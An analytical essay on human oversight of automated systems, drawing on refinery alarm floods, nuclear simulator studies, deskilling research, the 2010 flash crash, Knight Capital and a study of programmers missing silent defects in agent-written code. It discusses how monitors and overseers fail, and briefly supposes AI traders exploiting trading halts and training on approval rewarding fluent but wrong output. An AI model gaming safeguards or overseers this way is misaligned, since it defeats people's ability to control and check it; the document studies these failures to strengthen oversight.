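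In its 2011 briefing *Alarm handling*, the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, compares the EEMUA recommendations with alarm rates at actual plants. A standing alarm is one that stays on.

| | Alarms a day (average) | Standing alarms (average) | Alarms in the busiest 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 9 | 10 |
| Oil and gas plants | 1,200 | 50 | 220 |
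| Petrochemical plants | 1,500 | 100 | 180 |
| Power plants | 2,000 | 65 | 350 |
| Other plants | 900 | 35 | 180 |

The power plants averaged 14 alarms every ten minutes and the petrochemical plants just over ten, so an average ten minutes at these plants met the definition of an alarm flood. However, a few faulty sensors can account for much of such an average. In a dissertation, Hills measured a company's alarms against the standards and found that very frequent alarms distort the performance figures. Hills also found that the share of alarms with high priority averaged five to six times the standard limit. If the limit is 5%, that share is 25–30%, which is far below the 87% at Milford Haven but still too high for operators to pick out the urgent alarms by their priority.

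Operators adapt to such systems by silencing alarms. In a 20-minute sample that Emerson presents as typical of plants without an alarm programme, operators acknowledged all eight new alarms but acted on only two. Another 12 alarms stayed on without anyone acting on them. A log of acknowledged alarms would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had understood them. Emerson sells alarm-management products, so it has an interest in showing poor results, but a plant can easily repeat the count by hand.

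The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms to about a tenth of their current number. Organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Removing an alarm can hide a state that someone needs to see, and a count of alarms per hour does not show whether the plant removed the right ones.

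### An alarm flood in 2022

In September 2022 a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated. Its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* puts the property damage at about $597 million and reports more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the accident, an average of 51 every ten minutes. The board found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the control room operators, who responded to critical ones late or wrongly.

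Operators received 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes, according to the summary of the findings by AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. That is close to the rate at Milford Haven 28 years earlier, but below the average peak of 350 that the Energy Institute briefing gives for power plants and not far above the 220 for oil and gas. An alarm flood makes operators less able to stop a disaster that something else has started. It does not cause one by itself, since most plants with peaks like these do not explode.

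At Toledo, as at Milford Haven, liquid filled a vessel meant for gas. Almost 24 hours before the fire, water built up in one of the refinery's processes, and problems spread from unit to unit until liquid naphtha, a flammable product of crude oil, overflowed into a drum that mixed fuel gas. According to AIHA, the operators had no procedures for dealing with liquid in that drum. When workers drained the drum, more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha escaped.

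Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think but would not have stopped the overflow. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) treats overflow prevention and the alarm flood as separate safety issues. Under overflow prevention, it examines ineffective safeguards and the refinery's reliance on human intervention, which HSE had warned against after Milford Haven. An automatic cutoff that stopped the inflow at a set level would have protected the drum even if nobody had noticed the alarm.

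The refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, has since added EEMUA guidance to its alarm policy. According to CSB's *Status change summary*, the company now measures alarm floods daily and monthly, and tracks every control desk that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review each case and identify a remedy. The board has closed its recommendation on alarms. This confirms that the company adopted the system, but not that its operators now face fewer floods.

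## Simulator experiments, automation and the loss of skill

Simulators let researchers vary the complexity of a fault and see how crews cope, which they can't do with a real accident such as the one at Three Mile Island. At Halden, in Norway, researchers gave 14 licensed crews a simple and a complex version of the same reactor fault and timed them. The experiment was part of the International HRA Empirical Study, which tested human reliability analysis (HRA), the methods experts use to predict how often operators will fail at a task.

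### One reactor fault in two versions

The fault was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the core leak into the feedwater, and radioactivity can then escape into the air. The crew had to work out which of three steam generators was leaking, then shut off the steam leaving it and the feedwater entering it.

In the simple version, radiation alarms sounded almost immediately. In the complex version, a large steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment, which shut down the reactor and closed the valves on the steam lines. The experimenters also disabled the remaining radiation readings. The main clue left was the water level in the leaking generator, which rose for no obvious reason.

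Each crew faced both versions, in a partly random order and without knowing about either in advance. The researchers allowed 20 minutes for the simple version and 25 for the complex one, partly based on what training staff expected. According to the NRC's 2009 report on the pilot phase, crews took 10 to 21 minutes on the simple version, and one crew was late. They took 20 to 45 minutes on the complex version, and seven crews were late. The fastest crew on the complex version took about as long as the slowest crew on the simple one.

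Crews spent nearly all the extra time on diagnosis. After opening the first emergency procedure, they took an average of 7 minutes to reach the procedure for a burst tube in the simple version and almost 21 in the complex one. They then took about 5 minutes to isolate the generator in the simple version and 6 in the complex one.

In the simple version, all 14 crews found the right procedure through the same step, a check for radiation. In the complex version, this check usually detected no radiation, and few crews, if any, considered that the closed valves were keeping it away from the detectors. Six crews turned first to the procedure for ending emergency injection. Nine eventually reached the right procedure without a written step directing them to it, mostly by reasoning from the rising water level.

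*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives results for other tasks in the study. The table shows how many crews failed to do each task in time.

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
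| Shut off a relief valve stuck partly open | 0 of 7 (indicator showed "open") | 7 of 7 (indicator showed "closed") |
| Start "feed and bleed" before the steam generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The crews cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure about as well in the complex version, because by then they knew what to do. They failed in large numbers only when information was missing or false. In the relief valve task, some crews got the kind of misleading signal that the crew at Three Mile Island had faced. All seven crews that failed the task had the false reading. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of that would have been 1 in 3,432.

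The feed-and-bleed task came from a separate scenario in which the plant lost all its feedwater. The procedure required crews to start feed-and-bleed once the water level fell below 12% in two of the three steam generators. In the harder condition, two gauges stuck just above 12% although the generators were empty, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never have started. Liao and colleagues saw some operators wait for a written condition even when they understood its purpose, apparently to save mental effort under stress. All seven late crews started within 25 minutes of the generators running dry.

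Crews were counted as failing when they missed a deadline, and the deadlines were often stricter than those in ordinary risk studies. The harder scenarios also combined faults that would rarely occur together. The sample is small, so even if none of ten crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. But the differences between conditions in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance.

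The experts who predicted these results without seeing them generally recognised which tasks would be hardest, but many underestimated the chance of failure on them. Some analyses barely distinguished tasks that no crew failed from tasks that most crews failed. Anyone who plans AI oversight around an assumed detection rate could also underestimate the chance of failure, especially in the cases that matter most.

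### What automation leaves to the operator

The supervisors at Halden had held that job for almost eight years on average. Automation can erode such experience. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can add to the problems of its human operators instead of removing them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
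2. People are bad at watching. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
3. Operators who only watch stop practising. Their manual skill fades, and so does their knowledge of how the plant behaves, since people recall most easily what they use often.
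4. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator who must take over suddenly has no time for that.
5. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the job then demands more skill than usual.

An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. These corrections add work and make the readings harder to interpret, because an odd value could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's clumsy control.

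Bainbridge described another problem that practice would not solve. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, no operator can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for making the decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. One solution is to have the computer use methods and work at a pace that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

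Bainbridge also reported a concern that operators at the time relied on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many people who now review AI-written code are in a similar position, since they learned to program before AI did most of the writing. The paper draws on earlier studies and industrial practice, and it explains how skills fade but does not estimate how fast.

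### Whether automation leaves operators worse prepared

The operator's mental picture of the plant, which Bainbridge described, is now called situation awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it as perceiving and comprehending the relevant states of one's environment. An operator with good situation awareness knows whether a valve is open and what that means for the plant.

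Researchers disagree about whether more automation reduces this awareness. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, defends the view that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but that people do worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence comes mainly from a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 studies of people working with different degrees of automation.

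On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. The average correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Because the meta-analysis used only rankings within each study, these figures show how consistently performance and situation awareness rose or fell as automation increased, but give little indication of how much.

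The trade-off looked sharpest when automation chose actions, as AI agents do, rather than only analysing information. For that kind of automation, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure comes from only two studies.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. Those four gave little support to the theory, but only one of them measured how people coped after the automation failed, so the theory had hardly been tested with professionals.

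Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then analysed such a test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Jamieson and Skraaning report that situation awareness rose with automation and that performance on the failure task did not get worse.

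Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms. The most serious is that a valve in the plant failed to close during the experiment, but the computer support kept working. Good support should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result does not show what happens when the support itself gives wrong advice or stops.

Another criticism was that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues also noted that the experiment did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference, with eight in each order of conditions.

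Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in a reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they argued that researchers had been unclear about which failures make a fair test, and described three aviation incidents that do not fit a narrow definition of automation failure.

The two sides may have measured different things. Professionals bring years of knowledge to a simulator, which could protect them where students with a few hours of training lose track. But the difference in what failed, the equipment or the automation, might alone explain the conflicting results. Someone who reviews code with an AI tool faces both kinds of failure. A bug in the code is like the broken valve, and a working tool may well help the reviewer find it. If the tool wrongly reports that the code is sound, the automation itself has failed, which is the situation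 the lumberjack effect describes. No large experiment with professionals has settled how well people do in that situation.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Experiments that last a few hours can show people losing track of a system but are too short to show a skill fading over months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after.

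Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The figures don't measure what share of patients with adenomas the doctors identified, since nobody knows how many had adenomas that the doctors missed.

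The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, which the study adjusted for, or the doctors may have been busier. The result is a reason to take loss of skill seriously, but it does not prove that AI caused the fall.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment, which gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them, and allowed only some of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The AI users did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

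That experiment covered a single session, and it measured skill that people failed to gain, not skill they lost. Some AI users did well, particularly those who asked the assistant to explain things, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn. Together, the two studies suggest that experienced reviewers may get worse at their work and that their successors may never learn to do it.

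### The case that overseeing AI agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues apply these concerns to AI agents in a position paper from August 2026, summarising their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to approve an agent's actions while pursuing their own goal, and after many requests they stop paying close attention. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can examine them.

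Even experienced developers therefore take shortcuts. Some assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers who rely on the agent also get less practice at doing the work themselves, so they become less able to notice when a shortcut has failed.

Mitchell and colleagues also see a danger in training AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job even harder.

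The paper presents no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites is about people who used AI to do a task, not people who reviewed an agent's work, and some of the evidence is developers' accounts of their own boredom. Reading difficult code all day might keep some skills sharp, so the claim that using AI weakens skills has better support than the claim that overseeing AI weakens them.

The paper sorts its remedies into six groups. The table gives examples from each.

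| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction before approval | The reviewer records a verdict before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent submits a complete unit of work for review, instead of asking about each step |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Planted errors; a check on whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; training in how to spot fluent but wrong output |
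| Scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers who gain nothing from approval and have no output targets to meet |

Many of these measures, including breaks and planted errors, do not depend on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the organisation could respond with a break or retraining. However, Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could have the same effect unless reviewers learn afterwards which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use it to judge performance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

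Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs someone to follow a plan and authorise actions as it runs. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This reply is plausible, but short studies and self-reports cannot show how people will cope after several years.

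Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, people often don't read them closely, and no interface can prevent fatigue after a long session.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that nobody has demonstrated that it will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with human aims, although some people expect this. Developers who plan to reach alignment by training on human approval also need an independent check that the approvals were sound.

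### Whether practice preserves skill

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach a plant's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

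*Novices as models of expert operators* notes that after Three Mile Island the NRC required plants to have simulators to test operators and provide the training they need to keep their licences. Operators at the Halden crews' home plant normally practised responding to a burst tube in the simulator twice a year, and practised the first emergency procedure at least ten times a year.

The Halden results fit the idea that practice helps with what people practise. All but one crew met the deadline on the simple fault, which the crews said they knew very well. Half missed the deadline on the complex version, whose parts most crews had seen in training, though not necessarily in that combination. But every crew had practised recently, so the study cannot show how much of the good performance came from training. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of practice and then give every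 crew the same fault.

Unaided work may also need more structure than occasionally switching off the AI provides. At the Polish centres, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used AI, so they still did many examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall in their results, those examinations were not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that doctors seldom learn about an adenoma they missed, whereas a simulator instructor can show a crew what it overlooked. Bainbridge thought that people develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on how well it works.

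Reviewers of AI-written code could practise in a similar way, by diagnosing known bugs without help and then seeing the answers. But a reviewer with 1,000 items and ten hours a week who spends one of those hours practising has about 32 seconds per item instead of 36. An organisation would have to reduce the queue or hire more reviewers to make up for the lost time, and the need to do so is hard to see while the agents seem to be doing well. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

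## Automated trading and the limits of trading halts

Automation can leave a control-room operator out of practice, but the plant changes little from year to year. In financial markets, automation changed what people had to watch. By 2010, firms' programs were trading faster than anyone could follow and reacting to one another's actions. Regulators, exchanges and the firms' own staff had to oversee faster trading, higher volume and more interactions, all at the same time.

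### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of what happened next, written by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

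The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so its target rose with volume. Selling more when trading is heavy makes sense if there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders rush to get rid of contracts they have just bought. The program could therefore sell faster as willing buyers became scarcer. During the crash and rebound, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

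The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

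Explaining the crash took much longer than the crash itself. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the main findings to 30 September, 21 weeks after the crash. Compliance Week reports that the preliminary document was 151 pages long and still listed six main working hypotheses and findings. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation, including placing deceptive E-mini orders just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

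Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders tended to take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moved. In a calm market this only speeds up small price changes, but in a falling market it can speed up the fall. The regulators' account drew partly on an early draft of the study, so the two do not independently confirm each other. The CFTC later cut off academic access to the data, which made the findings harder to check.

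### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The flash crash involved many firms, none of which could see the others' programs. Knight Capital, a US broker, had only its own software to understand on 1 August 2012, and its staff still could not find the fault in time. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted the shares already traded and did not retest the function, which could no longer tell when it had filled an order.
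2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
3. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
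4. The market opened at 9:30 a.m., and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping, even after it had filled the customers' requests.
5. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

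The emails gave Knight a chance to prevent the loss, but a reader would have had to connect them with a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building in one account. That account combined trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when volume was high.

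The account's limit was $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. At their average growth rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving the system would also have revealed the problem, whatever its cause.

### Safeguards that need no diagnosis

A trading halt stops all trading in a security when its price moves too far. A pre-trade limit blocks a firm's orders before they reach the market. Like a reactor's automatic protection, both act on a measurement, so nobody has to identify the fault first. The table shows the main US versions.

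| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause | Risk of a cascade of price falls | Stopped trading for five seconds in May 2010 |
| Single-stock circuit breaker, from June 2010 | A price move of 10% within five minutes | Stops trading in the stock for five minutes |
| Limit up-limit down, from 2013 | Orders stuck at the edge of a price band for 15 seconds | Stops trading in the stock for five minutes |
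| Market-wide circuit breaker | A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes |
| Pre-trade limit | An order that breaches a price, size or capital limit, or looks like a duplicate | Blocks the order |

Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, explain how the price bands work. If a share's average price over the past five minutes is $100 and the band is 5% either way, no trade can take place below $95 or above $105. If the lowest offer from sellers drops to $95 while buyers bid less, the market has 15 seconds to clear the orders at $95. If it doesn't, the share's main exchange halts trading everywhere for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction. The 15-second wait helps separate a momentary lack of buyers from a lasting change in value, without anyone having to judge which it is.

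Pauses can help because they give people and programs time to place new orders. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, says the five-second pause let traders supply the missing buy orders. It has an interest in praising its own system, and the fall might have ended anyway. However, many individual shares, which had no uniform pause of this kind until the following month, kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, provided that exchanges coordinate how trading reopens.

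Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, compared the price bands with the simpler circuit breakers that preceded them. Under the bands, halts became less frequent for large companies' shares and a group of heavily traded funds, but more frequent for other securities. Prices generally returned to within the earlier band after a halt, which suggests that temporary shortages of buyers or sellers triggered many halts. But the number of cancelled trades, which they used as a proxy for clear errors, did not fall overall. The comparison covers different periods, so other changes in the market could explain part of these results.

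A halt based on prices would have been a poor defence against Knight's error. The firm's trades helped to move only 37 of the 154 affected stocks by more than 10%, so most could have kept trading. Pre-trade limits were better suited to this kind of error, and an SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have them. Knight had concluded that it complied, but its review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if its order-sending system failed.

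Knight had missed an earlier warning too. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. A pre-trade limit can save staff from having to diagnose a fault in an emergency, but someone must work out beforehand where the limit is needed and connect it to the orders.

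### When halts added to the disorder

US share prices fell sharply on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the SEC staff's summary of the day. The New York Stock Exchange, which opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the usual start. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of investments but trade like a single share, were already trading, so people had to price them before many of the shares they held had opened on their main exchange.

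The post-2010 rules triggered 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them affected just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

Some funds' prices were slow to recover because of the rules for reopening. After a halt, the exchange NYSE Arca let a fund reopen only within a set range of its last price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 per share, but a lack of buyers has pushed its price down to $60. If the permitted range is 10%, the fund cannot reopen above $66, even if every trader knows it is worth more. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the restrictions slowed the rebound and contributed to further volatility.

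ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* argues that the halts worked but the reopenings did not. Exchanges set reopening prices in different ways, and some returned waiting orders to brokers while others held them. Some halts came within a minute of a reopening. ICI represents fund companies, so it had a reason to blame the exchanges rather than the funds.

Problems with opening and reopening do not fully explain the disorder. InvestmentNews reported that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, by Gerig and Murphy, found that halts in funds resulted from a surge in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. The halts therefore did not start the disorder, but the way exchanges reopened trading probably prolonged it in some funds.

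The market-wide circuit breaker failed in the opposite way, by not triggering. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 7.8% at its lowest point, and the current value of its holdings fell 8%. The official index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% needed for a halt, because it used Friday's closing price for every NYSE-listed stock that had not yet opened on that exchange. Such a rule can work without anyone diagnosing a crash, but only if the measurement that triggers it is accurate.

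NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* proposed longer halts when buy and sell orders did not balance, changes to the price bands to make recovery smoother, and the same reopening procedure on every exchange. The SEC records a related change in which a share's first price band now starts from its previous closing price if its opening auction has no trades.

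### What Brunnermeier means by asymmetric understanding

Investigators were eventually able to describe the rules behind the flash crash and Knight's loss in a few sentences. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), written for the August 2026 meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, describes a future in which people could not explain such rules. The paper is an openly speculative argument about an adverse scenario, not evidence that markets have reached one. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, expects the advantages of AI to outweigh the risks, and lists cheaper financial advice, better fraud detection and supervision, and faster analysis of crises.

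Economists usually worry about asymmetric information, in which one party knows a fact the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that its gearbox is worn when the buyer does not, but the buyer knows what a worn gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to look for one. Inspections, contracts and audits can reduce the problem because both sides describe the car in the same terms.

In Brunnermeier's definition, someone understands a question if adding more correct detail to their picture of the world would not change their answer. Understanding is asymmetric when one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, but the other's best picture of the first party is systematically wrong. For example, an AI trader might learn how people react to falling prices, while its own decisions follow patterns that people cannot express in terms they know.

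In Brunnermeier's example, from a 2016 match in the board game Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake. The asymmetry disappeared once they understood the reason for the move. A system that is merely opaque does not meet the definition either. Doctors used aspirin for about seven decades before scientists explained how it worked, but they could rely on trials because a drug, unlike an AI trader, cannot change its behaviour in response to being studied.

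### Why an off switch may not be enough

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes. They work because people use the pause to make sense of prices and then resume trading. If nobody can explain why prices moved, traders may stay away even after a pause. AI traders could also learn to exploit halts by triggering one to freeze out rivals, or by preparing to profit from the reopening auction.

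A kill switch that shut down all AI trading could make matters worse. Programs supply most of the market's standing offers to buy and sell, so shutting them down would remove those offers all at once. Firms would lose trades that protected them against losses, and lenders might demand more cash from them. If human traders could not take over, authorities might not dare to use the switch. This is why Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion".

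Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, argued that finance would need a kill switch because AI could behave unpredictably in its first crisis. The two views are compatible if a backup is ready to take over when the AI is switched off, and Brunnermeier proposes segmented markets to provide one. One trading venue would handle slow, simple orders and another fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could move essential trading to the slow one. Trading on the slow venue would also keep people's skills in use.

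Segmentation would make the market less efficient in normal times, because splitting buyers and sellers between venues makes it harder for them to find each other. It might also isolate trouble less well than Brunnermeier hopes. In May 2010, traders who bought E-minis and sold shares spread the selling from one market to the other. Anyone who can trade in both of Brunnermeier's venues could do the same, so regulators would have to restrict the links between the venues before a crisis. The paper does not resolve how to do this without losing too much ordinary trading.

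Brunnermeier also favours simple, strict rules, such as a minimum leverage ratio, because a finely tuned rule gives a better-informed opponent more to exploit. Blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and Brunnermeier concedes that this "is a retreat, and it should be named as one". The events of August 2015 partly support simplicity, since differences between reopening rules added to the confusion. However, more detail is not always harmful, as the more finely tuned price bands reduced halts among large companies' shares.

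The paper also suggests that supervisors could vet the AI models that financial firms use, much as they approve the models banks use to measure their own risk. This suggestion is harder to defend, because supervisors approved German banks' models without noticing how far those models understated risk.

Regulators could instead require a person to approve large trades. If the threshold is too high, the AI can make dangerous trades without review, and if it is too low, people start approving everything. At any threshold, a person who cannot understand a trade can only approve it blindly, which gives the firm someone to hold responsible without giving it more control. Knight's staff had a milder version of this problem, because they could see the position growing but not what was causing it. An enforced limit would have stopped the orders while they looked for the cause.

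## People who check the work of AI agents

Knight Capital's staff could see that something was wrong, but someone who reviews an AI agent's work often gets no such sign. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, edits the files and reports that it has finished. The programmer who made the request must then judge code they neither planned nor wrote, which may run cleanly while breaking one of its rules. An error that sets off no warning and passes the checks provided is a silent defect.

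Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted silent defects in code that an agent produced for 36 programmers. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code that visibly failed for the third. The programmers' code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

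The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%.

### A refund that disappears

In the billing task, the agent had to write a function that adds up each member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The planted defect made the function ignore refunds as well. The table uses illustrative amounts to show how three possible tests would turn out.

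| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A €50 charge | €50 | €50 |
| A €50 charge and a cancelled €20 charge | €50 | €50 |
| A €50 charge and a €50 refund | €0 | €50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The second is a sensible test of a real requirement, so a programmer who stopped there would have good reason to believe, wrongly, that the code was correct.

The billing defect was the easiest of the six to find. The hardest was in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. One extra character in a comparison made the function merge a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00, as if they overlapped.

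| Task | Silent defect | Programmers who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
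| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The share of programmers who fixed a defect varied ninefold between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers to flag work they felt unsure about would have caught few of these errors.

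### Where the checking failed

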